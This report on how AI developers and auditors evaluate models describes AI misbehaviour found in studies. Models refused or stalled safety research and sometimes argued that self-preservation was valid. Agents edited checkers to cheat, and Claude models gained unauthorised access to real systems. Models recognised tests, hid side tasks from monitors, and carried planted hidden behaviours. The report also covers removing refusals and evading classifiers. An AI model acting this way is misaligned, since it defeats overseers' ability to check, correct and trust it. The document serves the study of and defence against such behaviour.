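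In biology, Anthropic found that refusals lowered scores in expert red-teaming, trials with people, and automated tests on known weapons. For these evaluations, it relied partly on an earlier helpful-only version of the model. It used the final version for automated tests on novel weapons, which involved designing biological sequences. The card's summary of the risk findings contradicts this, saying that all the evaluations used the final version.

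The experts who worked with the helpful-only version rated how much it helped them on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 means insight comparable to a world-leading expert's. The biologists gave it a median of 2, meaning it saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third rated it 0. In the automated tests, the model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable. It also scored 0.58 on a set of virology questions with images, compared with an expert average of 0.22. Anthropic says that several of the scores came from the earlier version, but doesn't specify which in its discussion of the results. This could matter for the 0.81 score because it is so close to the threshold, although Anthropic already treats the model as able to help with known weapons.

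Few published results compare the same model with and without its safeguards. The clearest comes from a simulated influence campaign in which Mythos 5.1 had to create social media accounts, post messages and deal with bans over several weeks. The helpful-only version scored a median of 29.5 out of 32 on a task about discouraging people from voting and 28.5 on one about inflaming social divisions. The fully trained version refused both. Anthropic called the result inconclusive as a measure of danger because the scores were near the maximum and the targets were simulated people. The result is clearer as a test of refusal training, since the whole gap came from refusals.

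Anthropic also compares cybersecurity performance with and without safeguards, but describes the results only in words. Without safeguards, Claude Opus 4.8 was somewhat more capable than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, on most tests. With safeguards, it performed about as well as Opus 4.7. Anthropic published no scores for Fable 5.1, because the classifiers fired on every kind of cybersecurity test it tried and redirected the requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic therefore concluded that Fable 5.1 offers no more help with hacking than Opus 4.8 does. That conclusion holds only for users who don't disguise their requests.

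OpenAI also tests models without the surrounding safeguards to measure their refusal training, which it leaves in place. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how well the model itself handles harmful requests and resists jailbreaks without protections such as classifiers.

### OpenAI's attempt at a worst case

Removing refusals shows what a model can do as it stands, but someone who has the weights can also train it to do more. Wallace and colleagues therefore tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity before OpenAI released it. They imagined an attacker who had expertise in machine learning, specialised data and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

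OpenAI first trained a version of gpt-oss only to stop refusing requests. For biology, it then combined that training with practice at browsing the web, answering public and internal biology questions, and finding errors that another model had inserted into laboratory protocols. For cybersecurity, it trained gpt-oss on 264 hacking exercises with a command line and a web browser, and blocked websites that contained the solutions.

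The biology scores rose substantially on many tests. The researchers attribute most of the gain to the removal of refusals and to browsing. But the original gpt-oss refused many questions on only one of their four main biology tests, Gryphon Free Response. The other three used harmless questions that require related skills, such as finding the mistake in a laboratory procedure, and gpt-oss answered them. A helpful-only model adds little on those tests, because the questions were written to avoid refusals. They are also a less direct measurement, since somebody has to judge how far skill at harmless procedures carries over to dangerous ones.

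In cybersecurity, the extra training barely helped. Scores on professional-level exercises rose by less than the margin of error. In simulated networks that required a longer attack, every model scored zero unless it received hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time poorly, misusing tools and giving up too early. The browser did not help much either, because the model did not try to use it 74 per cent of the time.

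Even after this training, gpt-oss scored lower than o3 on almost all of OpenAI's own tests and one point higher on a single biology test. The two models scored about the same on average across four further tests run with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that an internal safety group reviewed the work and concluded that the model had not reached the company's "High" capability level in either field. The results contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

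For biology, the comparison with o3 was fair in one important respect, because the researchers used a helpful-only version of it. They lacked the capacity to give rival open-weight models the same malicious training, so they probably underestimated those models. They also acknowledge that their training data was small and incomplete, and that better software around the model might have improved its performance. The study is therefore good evidence that removing refusals and adding this training did not produce a model far ahead of its rivals, but weaker evidence about the most that a determined attacker could achieve.

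Wallace and colleagues also removed refusals to check whether another safeguard had worked. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's pretraining data and roughly halved the amount of some other biology data. To test whether this had reduced the model's knowledge, the researchers gave the same training against refusals to o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way. They expected o4-mini to do better on biology, but found no such gap. They needed to remove refusals from both models because, if one had still refused, a difference in willingness could have looked like a difference in knowledge.

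### A laboratory trial with the classifiers off

All of these tests score what a model writes or does on a computer. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps people with little laboratory experience do the physical work. They randomly assigned 153 people to use the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks, the participants used harmless materials to attempt five tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

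The models ran with their safety classifiers off. Hong and colleagues list them by their commercial names and do not describe them as helpful-only, so they presumably kept their refusal training and belong in the second row of the invented table.

The models made no significant difference to the main result. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The AI group did better at growing cells (69 per cent against 55 per cent), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

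So few people finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing them, a study of this size would have detected it only about 36 per cent of the time. The researchers had planned for success rates of 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it.

The evidence suggests that error and inexperience explain the result better than the models withholding help. In the DNA assembly task, the models often suggested the wrong sequences and reagents, and participants in both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model. Since the work was harmless, the models may also have been unlikely to refuse. But a study that used openly dangerous tasks with the same model versions could run into many refusals, which would make its result hard to interpret.

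Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. The models date from mid-2025, and participants had only four hours of training in using them. The kind of task also matters, since writing a plan is easier to do by text than carrying it out in a laboratory. In UK AISI's work, non-experts who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory plan for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet.

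### Is the variant a fair stand-in for the released model?

A helpful-only model is useful only if it resembles the released model in everything except its tendency to refuse. The training that removes refusals can also make the model more or less capable. If the training examples are full of detailed biology, the model may learn some of it, and its score will then overstate what the released weights contain. OpenAI deliberately trained one version of gpt-oss on biology, so the separate version trained only against refusals better isolates their effect.

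Training can also make the helpful-only variant worse. Anthropic found that the helpful-only versions of both Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 refused or underperformed on a small share of dangerous or borderline biology tasks, though it did not think this changed its conclusions. Experts also found that the helpful-only Mythos 5.1 gave overoptimistic plans and dismissed practical obstacles until challenged. Anthropic saw some of the same faults in the ordinary version, but thinks they may be more pronounced in the helpful-only one. If so, the experts' ratings understate how useful the released model would be to someone who got past its safeguards.

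Developers can search the transcripts for such problems. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's account of using another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to grade 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests for signs of refusal, deliberate inaccuracy or low helpfulness. Some of the transcripts came from a helpful-only version. This method can find refusals and thin answers, but it is less likely to catch a plausible wrong answer on a subject where the grading model is weak.

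The tested model may also differ from the released one because it comes from earlier in training. The helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 came from an earlier point in training, though Anthropic calls it representative of the final model, and OpenAI tested a near-final version of gpt-oss. If later training improved the model, tests of the earlier version will understate its capabilities. Giving auditors more time can make this worse. Charnock and colleagues favour at least 20 business days of testing but acknowledge that a model may change significantly in that time.

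Auditors can also roughly estimate this error by comparing versions on harmless questions, as described earlier, if the developer supplies the ordinary version from the same point in training as the helpful-only model. If that version scores 70 per cent and the released model scores 76, later training has added about six points on that test, so the helpful-only score is probably too low.

Small gaps between models deserve little weight. When Anthropic updated the settings of a virology test that includes images, Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. A difference of three or four points between a helpful-only version of one model and the final version of another could easily come from the test, the training or the date of the version.

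Charnock and colleagues say that helpful-only models help evaluators better estimate the upper bound on a model's dangerous capabilities. However, a helpful-only model's score is an upper bound only for the methods the evaluator tried. In two weeks, UK AISI raised a leading model's score on a set of hacking tasks by nearly 10 percentage points by improving its instructions and the software and tools around it. An attacker who works harder on these than the evaluator did can therefore exceed the helpful-only score without changing the model's weights.

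The helpful-only score greatly exaggerates what most users could get from the model. The testing company Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1's safeguards, with more than 6,500 requests, and could not get a complete working exploit from that model alone on any of its tasks. With the classifiers off, the same weights had produced exploits in 98 per cent of the Firefox trials. The two sets of tasks differ, so comparing the figures does not measure the effect of the classifiers. Readers still need both results, because Trajectory Labs' result indicates what an ordinary subscriber can do and the 98 per cent indicates what someone with Mythos 5.1 can do.

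The usual reply to these objections is to test both versions, which works if the tests match. In most published results they don't, because the developer runs the helpful-only model on one set of tasks and attacks the public system on another. A proper comparison would use the same questions, tools, number of attempts and system prompt for every version, and report blocks, refusals, wrong answers and correct answers separately. It would also need people trying to get past the public system's safeguards.

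## Do safeguard-free variants help or mislead when the question is what a model tends to do?

Removing refusals makes a misuse evaluation more accurate, but it can distort a propensity evaluation. Refusal training helps shape what the released model tends to do, so a tester who removes it may change the tendency under study. Switching off a classifier avoids this problem because it leaves the model unchanged.

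### Four versions of one test

Suppose a tester asks a coding agent to repair the hardware chain's stock-control program, and an automatic checker decides whether the repair works. The agent could cheat by editing the checker. A cybersecurity classifier mistakes many such edits for hacking and ends the run. The tester runs the task 200 times with each combination of refusal training and classifier, and gets these invented results:

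| | Classifier on | Classifier off |
|---|---|---|
| Released model, with refusal training | 2 runs cheat, 14 blocked | 12 runs cheat |
| Helpful-only model | 5 runs cheat, 32 blocked | 30 runs cheat |

Testing the released model with its classifier off gives the best estimate of the model's own tendency to cheat, which is 6 per cent of runs. Turning the classifier on cuts the rate that users of the product would experience to 1 per cent, but it doesn't make the model more honest.

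With the classifier off, the helpful-only model cheats in 15 per cent of runs, compared with 6 per cent for the released model. The difference is three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. If the models differ only in their refusal training, that training accounts for the difference. A tester with access to just the helpful-only model would overestimate the released model's cheating rate by a factor of two and a half.

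With the classifier on, the gap between the models shrinks to 1.5 points, which could easily be chance. A tester with access only to filtered systems might wrongly conclude that the training made no difference. In the bottom row, the classifier cuts cheating from 30 runs to 5, which shows how much it would catch if refusal training failed.

Some evidence about tendencies comes from released models run with their classifiers off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems during hacking evaluations. As is standard in such tests, the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that ship with released versions. Their attempts are evidence about the models, but the public product might have blocked some of those attempts.

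### What refusals and filters can hide

Much of the behaviour that propensity evaluations look for appears late in a long task, so a classifier that ends the run early can prevent the tester from seeing it. Classifiers can also divert requests to another model. Anthropic sends Fable 5's flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8, so a tester who leaves the classifiers on may be recording the older model's behaviour at the moments of most interest.

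Refusals also reduce the evidence. If a model completes 100 tasks without sabotaging any, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that the sabotage rate is below about 3 per cent. If it refuses 60 of them and completes the other 40 honestly, that limit rises to about 7 per cent and applies only to the kinds of task the model accepts. The refused tasks may be the ones the model objects to most and so has the strongest motive to sabotage.

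A refusal is also not always good conduct. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan reports Anthropic's warning that a model that refuses every question about suicide could score well on a refusal test while failing someone in crisis. Anthropic recommends measuring both how often a model complies with harmful requests and how often it rejects harmless ones.

Auditors can use a helpful-only model to avoid refusals and as a comparison with the released model. If both models flatter users or cheat equally often, safety training probably neither caused nor reduced the behavior, and a developer who wants to fix it would look at the rest of the training.

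### GPT-4o with and without safety training

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) includes a test of whether safety training affects emergent misalignment, a side effect of fine-tuning in which a model trained on bad examples in one narrow area starts to misbehave in many others. The researchers ran the same experiments on the standard GPT-4o and on a helpful-only version.

Before any fine-tuning on bad examples, the helpful-only version scored 7 per cent for misalignment. It misbehaved only in a few narrow areas, for example by suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user. After fine-tuning on incorrect answers, both versions became highly misaligned, to a similar degree.

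The helpful-only model correctly indicated how the standard model would respond to bad training data. But a tester who had only that version might have reported that GPT-4o suggests suicide to vulnerable people, when the cause could have been the way the variant was made. Its developers had filtered safety-related questions and refusals out of its training data, then rewarded it for answering every query. That reward also influences the model's behavior, so the two versions differ by more than the absence of refusal training.

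Training for harmlessness may also affect habits that have little to do with refusing. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) compares reward models, which score a language model's replies during training. Reward models trained on helpfulness alone did better where the right response was to answer rather than refuse, but those trained on harmlessness did better on tests, including one of factual accuracy, that penalise misleading or poor replies that look helpful.

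A chat model trained only to score well on helpfulness might therefore become less honest as well as more compliant. This is only a plausible inference, since the study did not train chat models this way, but it fits the experts' complaint that the helpful-only Mythos 5.1 gave overoptimistic plans. Testing such a variant for honesty or flattery could make the released model look worse than it is.

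### UK AISI's search for research sabotage

UK AISI has tested whether models working as research assistants inside an AI company would undermine safety research (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). It tested OpenAI's GPT-5 and three Claude models: Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release snapshot of Opus 4.5. None was a helpful-only model. The researchers could read the Claude models' full chains of thought, but not GPT-5's.

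The researchers used Petri, an open-source tool in which one language model tests another. The evaluator model, here Sonnet 4.5, writes the system prompt, plays the user and makes up the results of any tools the tested model calls. It can also rewind the conversation to try a different approach, for example after a refusal. The standard version of Petri often produced unconvincing simulations with suspiciously convenient tools, so the researchers built their own version, which imitates Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, as if the company were using it internally. To build it, they inspected the requests that the real Claude Code sends.

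Each scenario combined four factors:

- the purpose of the research, such as making a model less inclined to preserve itself or to report wrongdoing without good cause;
- the method, such as writing training data or choosing monitors;
- whether the model to be changed was the tested model itself or another one;
- whether the tested model worked alone or with a user.

In one combination, a model would have to write training examples that make it less protective of itself, and it could sabotage the work by writing poor ones. For comparison, other scenarios had ordinary purposes, such as improving a model's mathematics.

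The researchers found no sabotage by any of the four models. A grading model flagged a small share of runs, but the flagged runs that people read were all false alarms. In most of these, the tested model had given reasonable grounds for a less than ideal choice. With no confirmed cases, the grader was also hard to tune, so nobody knows how much sabotage it would miss.

The researchers found that Sonnet 4.5 and the Opus 4.5 snapshot often refused, while Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 refused much less. The purpose of the research had the most effect on whether they refused. The two models that refused often sometimes argued that self-preservation was valid in some circumstances, or that AI models should be able to report wrongdoing. They also objected to training themselves without proper human oversight, but the overall refusal rate was no different when the scenario involved changing another model.

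A helpful-only version would probably have accepted more of these tasks, but it might have been a poor substitute for the released model. The refusals came from objections to the research, and those objections could also give a model a reason to sabotage it. If the training that removed the refusals also removed the objections, the variant would have less motive for sabotage than the released model, and its good behaviour would be falsely reassuring. This is the opposite of the error in the cheating example.

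Souly and colleagues overcame some refusals without changing the weights. Models working alone often marked a task as finished without attempting it. The evaluator then sent automatic notices asking them to continue, and after two or three of these they sometimes did the work. The researchers also met refusals in their own work. Sonnet 4.5 refused to help one of them edit transcripts so that models would mistake a test for real use. It agreed after the researcher wrote a list of questions and answers explaining why the research mattered, but the Opus 4.5 snapshot still refused. Persuasion of this kind doesn't alter the model being tested, though a model that has just read a defence of the research may behave differently.

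The evaluator could also provoke refusals. It was instructed to convince the tested model that the task was against its interests, and it sometimes rewrote harmless tasks to fit that claim. For example, it changed a task about improving mathematics into one about teaching models to do students' homework. Without those instructions, Sonnet 4.5 refused less often, but the Opus 4.5 snapshot refused slightly more.

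### When a model recognises a test

If a model sabotaged research only when it was confident that nobody would catch it, it would behave well in any test it recognised. Souly and colleagues therefore counted how often the models mentioned that they might be in a test. The Opus 4.5 snapshot did so in 12.7 per cent of cases without reasoning and 17.1 per cent with it, compared with 26.5 and 36.3 per cent for Sonnet 4.5. These figures measure recognition imperfectly, because a model can suspect a test without mentioning it, and the models that did mention one often went on to reason as if the situation were real.

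The researchers also asked the Claude models which of two transcripts came from a test. They took records of UK AISI staff using Claude Code, had a language model summarise the tasks, and ran the same tasks through their simulation. The models could not reliably distinguish the real sessions from the simulated ones. The Opus 4.5 snapshot did best, with 62 per cent correct, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The models were much more accurate on the sabotage scenarios, and often pointed to the high stakes and sensitive subject.

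A better simulation cannot remove suspicion that comes from the task itself. Souly and colleagues argue that this matters less if the task also occurs in real use, because the model would be just as suspicious there. But companies probably don't yet give models many high-stakes tasks of this kind, so a model has good reason to think such a request is a test.

Test recognition can also distort a comparison between a released model and a helpful-only one. Suppose both cheat in 10 per cent of the runs they believe are real and never in runs they recognise as tests. If the released model recognises 40 per cent of the runs as tests and the helpful-only model recognises none, their measured cheating rates will be 6 and 10 per cent. The tester would conclude that safety training had made the model more honest, when it had only made the model better at recognising tests. Measuring how often each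 model recognises tests would help expose this error.

Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that the company is building test scenarios from real internal transcripts and realistic infrastructure. It also intends to keep arguments for safety that do not depend on realistic tests, such as those based on monitoring models in use.

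### Raw reasoning and summaries

A summary of a model's chain of thought can omit a doubt or suspicion that the raw text contains. In UK AISI's study, GPT-5 never mentioned being in a test. But the researchers could not see its reasoning, and the model wrote little else while using tools, so its rate of zero can't be compared with the figures for the Claude models.

The raw reasoning also helped explain why the Opus 4.5 snapshot refused slightly less often when it could reason first. It sometimes considered refusing, then decided it was overthinking the wider implications and should just complete the task. A summary that kept only the decision would have omitted this hesitation. Souly and colleagues also cite a March 2025 report by Apollo Research that Claude Sonnet 3.7 often recognized when it was in an alignment evaluation.

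An agent's reasoning is particularly useful for judging its intent. In a June progress report, METR (2026) plots incidents of misbehaviour by how deceptive the agent was and how far it knowingly went beyond what the user intended. A list of commands rarely shows what an agent knew. In the four incidents that Anthropic assessed, the evaluation had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected it to real systems. Claude could have issued the same command whether it believed it was in a simulation or had realised the target was real, and its reasoning is the most direct evidence of which was true.

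That evidence can still mislead, because a model's stated reasons may not have caused its answer. The probability of an answer a is p(a | x, r), where x is the prompt and r is the chain of thought. The answer depends on the prompt directly as well as through the reasoning, so something in the prompt can influence the answer without appearing in the reasoning.

For example, an agent might have to choose between two similar paint suppliers, one of them owned by the agent's developer. It might pick that supplier in 80 runs out of 100 when the prompt mentions the connection, and in 50 out of 100 when it doesn't. If every chain of thought discussed only delivery times, none would reveal the reason for about 30 of the choices.

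A tester who can supply the reasoning and score the answer can keep one chain of thought fixed, delete the remark about ownership from the prompt, and score the same answer again. If the answer's probability falls, the remark was affecting it directly. If the probability stays the same, the remark may still have shaped the reasoning, perhaps by making the agent look for points in that supplier's favour.

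Training can make a model's reasoning less reliable as evidence. If a grader sees the chain of thought and rewards reasoning that looks good, the model may learn to write acceptable reasoning without behaving any better. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 report, thezvi lists exposing the chain of thought to grading pressure "quite a lot" as one of the topics covered.

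Newer models may also be better at keeping a plan out of their reasoning. In SHADE-Arena, a test that gives a model a harmful side task, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 tended to reveal the task by mentioning it in their reasoning, but thezvi notes that Opus 4.6 was much better at avoiding this. Anthropic also trained on paraphrased versions of Opus 4.6's reasoning to check whether the model was hiding messages in the wording. Performance on competition mathematics did not drop, which suggests that the exact wording carried nothing important. But as thezvi points out, a model has no reason to hide anything while solving a mathematics problem.

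### How far METR trusts the evidence

METR has reviewed two of Anthropic's risk assessments in 2026, and both times it accepted the conclusion but doubted the evidence about the models' tendencies. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6's misaligned actions leading to catastrophe was very low but not negligible. It mainly disagreed with Anthropic about how well the company's alignment assessment could detect misbehaviour. The model might have recognised the tests, and METR knew of minor misaligned behaviour that the assessment had missed. METR said it was more confident in the conclusion because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

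Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers newer models, including Mythos 5. It gives four reasons for thinking that severe misalignment is very unlikely to pervade these models unnoticed: the alignment assessment, experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, and an analysis of how the company trained the new models.

In October, METR published a review of that argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing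 examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. That weakens one of the arguments Anthropic relies on in case its models recognise tests.

METR's reviewers worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. The review therefore assesses Anthropic's reasoning and evidence but includes no propensity tests of its own. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part, but it made no redactions, and METR says its conclusions did not change.

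If limited capability is the main reason the risk is low, helpful-only models can support the case while avoiding most of the problems described above. A tester can instruct one to sabotage a task without being noticed, then count how often it succeeds. Because this test measures ability, the model's willingness to follow the instruction helps. If the model fails repeatedly despite a serious effort to help it succeed, that would support the limited-capability argument, which METR found most convincing. If it often succeeds, the developer would have to rely on its safeguards and on evidence about the model's tendencies, in which METR has much less confidence.

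## How much better do audits get when this access is added?

To measure how much deeper access improves audits, researchers need models whose faults they already know, so that they can count how often auditors with different kinds of access find those faults. They usually have to build these models themselves.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, varied how much of the model the auditor sees, how many queries the auditor can make, and how large a detector the auditor trains. The detector is a small neural network that takes in the information available at a given access level and outputs a verdict. The lowest access level provides only the model's output. Higher levels add logits or log-probabilities, then the activations of hidden layers, one layer at a time, working back from the output. They trained detectors 64 times for every combination,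 with different random choices each time, and looked for combinations that performed equally well. Where more queries make up for less access, an auditor and a developer can negotiate a trade between the two.

### Two tasks with small classifiers

The first task was to measure a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people:

Δ = | mean prediction for group 1 − mean prediction for group 0 |

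Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers with different gaps and gave the detector between 4 and 100 queries to estimate each gap. More access reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the detector was reasonably large, and using a larger detector reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10.

This is to be expected, because the gap is defined by the model's outputs, and seeing how the model reached each decision doesn't enlarge the sample of outputs. If a loan model approves about half of each group, for example, an auditor who tries two applicants from each group estimates the gap with a standard error of 0.5, and one who tries 50 from each gets 0.1.

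In the second task, the developer cheats by returning the model's response to a different loan applicant from the one the auditor submitted. With only the yes-or-no decision, the detector's AUROC stayed at about 0.50, no better than guessing, however much data it had. Averaged over data amounts and detector sizes, the logit added 0.08 to the AUROC, the last hidden layer 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input 0.05.

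The logit helps less when the developer cheats carefully. In the main experiment, the substitute applicant got the opposite decision with about the same confidence, so a logit of 2.0 might become −1.9. The researchers also tried choosing the most similar applicant with the opposite decision. Those applicants were close to the model's decision boundary, so their logits were near zero, and the logit alone was enough for near-perfect detection. A developer who knows that the auditor will see the logits can choose substitutes with similar confidence, so the smaller gain in the main experiment is more realistic for deliberate cheating.

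### Detecting lies in four language models

The third task is the most useful here, because it involves full-sized language models (Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B) and measures log-probabilities separately. In each stored conversation, a user asks whether a statement is true, and the system prompt tells the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise gets right.

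The detector saw the question and the reply but not the system prompt, which would have revealed the answer. With log-probability access, it also received eight numbers about the reply, including the average and lowest log-probability of the reply's tokens and how widely the model spread its probability at each step. To compute all eight, an auditor needs to be able to get log-probabilities for text it supplies and see the full distribution over the vocabulary, which is more than most services offer.

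The table shows the average AUROC with 3,000 conversations and the largest detector.

| Model | Text only | Log-probabilities added | One hidden layer added | Six hidden layers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B | 0.798 | 0.883 | 0.961 | 0.989 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.925 | 0.932 | 0.984 | 0.994 |
| Llama 70B | 0.877 | 0.915 | 0.984 | 0.989 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.855 | 0.884 | 0.996 | 0.998 |
| Average | 0.863 | 0.904 | 0.981 | 0.993 |

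Goyal and colleagues emphasise a different comparison, in which 3,000 conversations without hidden layers give 0.90 and 100 conversations with one hidden layer give 0.92. The 0.90 already includes log-probabilities, and text alone gives 0.86. Log-probabilities therefore account for just under a third of the total gain between text alone and six hidden layers, and the first hidden layer accounts for most of the rest.

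These differences are larger than they look. Suppose the detector's scores for lies and honest replies form two bell curves of equal width, and the auditor accepts false alarms on 1 per cent of honest replies. A detector with an AUROC of 0.863 would then catch about 22 per cent of the lies, compared with 32 per cent at 0.904 and 73 per cent at 0.981.

Log-probabilities can also reduce the number of conversations the detector needs to learn from, which is useful when people have to label each one by hand. With log-probabilities and 1,000 conversations, the average was 0.871, slightly better than with text alone and 3,000 conversations. With only 100 conversations, log-probabilities added just 0.03 on average and nothing for Gemma, because the detector had too few examples to learn how to use them.

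On average, no amount of data the researchers tried made up for having no access to a hidden layer. Mistral was an exception: log-probabilities with 3,000 conversations scored higher (0.883) than one hidden layer with 100 conversations (0.849). Averaged over every amount of data and size of detector, the first hidden layer added 0.13 to the score, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. A detector 25 times larger added at most 0.035 when data was plentiful. More varied data might have helped more than these figures suggest, because each model had only about 450 different statements and the larger samples mostly repeated them.

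The gain also depends on how much an auditor can learn from the text alone. Gemma's lies were easy to recognise from the wording, so log-probabilities could add little. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes the same pattern in other work on access to a model's internals, which has helped less than hoped where the transcript is already enough to answer the question.

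### New kinds of lie

An auditor rarely knows in advance what sort of lie to look for, so Goyal and colleagues ran the trained detectors, unchanged, on three other kinds. The model either denied knowing the answer to a dangerous question, gave a different answer to a dangerous multiple-choice question than it gave in a neutral setting, or claimed a personality opposite to the one it normally describes. For detectors that used all the data and every hidden layer, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67.

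The most likely reason is that the detectors had learned to recognize instructed lies rather than lying in general. Every lie in their training data followed an instruction to deceive. The detectors weren't given that instruction, but the model was, and its activations may have reflected it. On Llama, the detectors held up best on the personality lies, where the system prompt can also tell the model to lie. Increasing the training data from 100 to 3,000 conversations lowered the AUROC on new lies by 0.015 to 0.028 for detectors with access to hidden layers, but raised it by 0.033 for those that had only text and log-probabilities.

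On the multiple-choice lies, two of the three models tested did best at the log-probability level:

| Model | Text only | Log-probabilities added | Six hidden layers added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 0.411 | 0.570 | 0.492 |
| Mistral 24B | 0.455 | 0.558 | 0.471 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.530 | 0.762 | 0.743 |

Goyal and colleagues suggest that eight numbers describing the shape of a distribution are too general to overfit to one kind of lie, while a hidden layer, which they condensed to 256 numbers, has enough detail to overfit. The replies here are also single letters, so the text contains almost no information, while the log-probabilities at least show how sure the model was of its choice. But for Llama and Mistral the best result is barely better than chance. Only Qwen's would be useful, and one hidden layer worked slightly better for Qwen (0.776).

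Even the better results on new lies can be misleading. Qwen's detector scored 0.870 on false denials of knowledge. But the lies in that set were all denials, while only 47 of the 2,000 honest replies were, so a detector could score well just by recognising "I don't know". When the researchers kept only the denials, honest and dishonest, the score fell to 0.624.

### Hidden behaviours and an automated auditor

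An auditor of a new model has to work out what might be wrong with it, which is harder than judging one reply at a time, as a lie detector does. To test this, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), most of them at or connected with Anthropic, built 56 models for *AuditBench*. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations about AI safety.

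Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. Some models learned from 6,000 conversations written by a helpful-only Claude model, half of which showed the behaviour. Others learned from 40,000 made-up documents that described the behaviour as something evaluators had observed. They then trained all the models not to confess, with either a milder or a stronger method. They report that before this step, models trained on documents confessed in about 51 per cent of tests and those trained on conversations in about 9 per cent. After the stronger method, the rates were about 2 and 1 per cent respectively.

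The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each model and then submitted up to ten guesses, and a grading model counted the audit as a success if any guess was right. Ten guesses is generous, so the success rates are more useful for comparison than as absolute figures. The agent audited each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools.

The basic set let the agent write system prompts and hold conversations. The other 12 each added one tool:

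- Three tools changed how the agent could sample from the model. With prefilling, the agent wrote the start of the model's reply. With user sampling, the model wrote the user's next message. With text completion, the model continued raw text with no chat format around it.
- Three more were "scaffolded" versions of these, in which a second AI model wrote many varied inputs, ran them all and handed over the results.
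- One supplied summaries and transcripts from Petri, the automated tester that UK AISI adapted for its sabotage study.
- Five read or altered the model's activations, for example by translating them into words or by pushing the model towards honesty.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion, used directly | 34.5–35.0% |
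| Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The agent did best with tools that the researchers call black-box. Tools that used activations raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest models, which were trained on documents and mildly trained against confessing. On models with the stronger training, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone. Steering models towards honesty was particularly harmful because they often admitted to faults they didn't have, which the agent then investigated.

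One example shows why the unusual sampling methods can work. A model had learned to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and to treat everyone else normally. The basic agent rarely discovered this because it had no reason to claim to work there. Scaffolded user sampling had the model write the user's side of the conversation, and some of the users it wrote said they were from Anthropic. The agent then tried claiming different employers and found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, while none of the activation tools helped.

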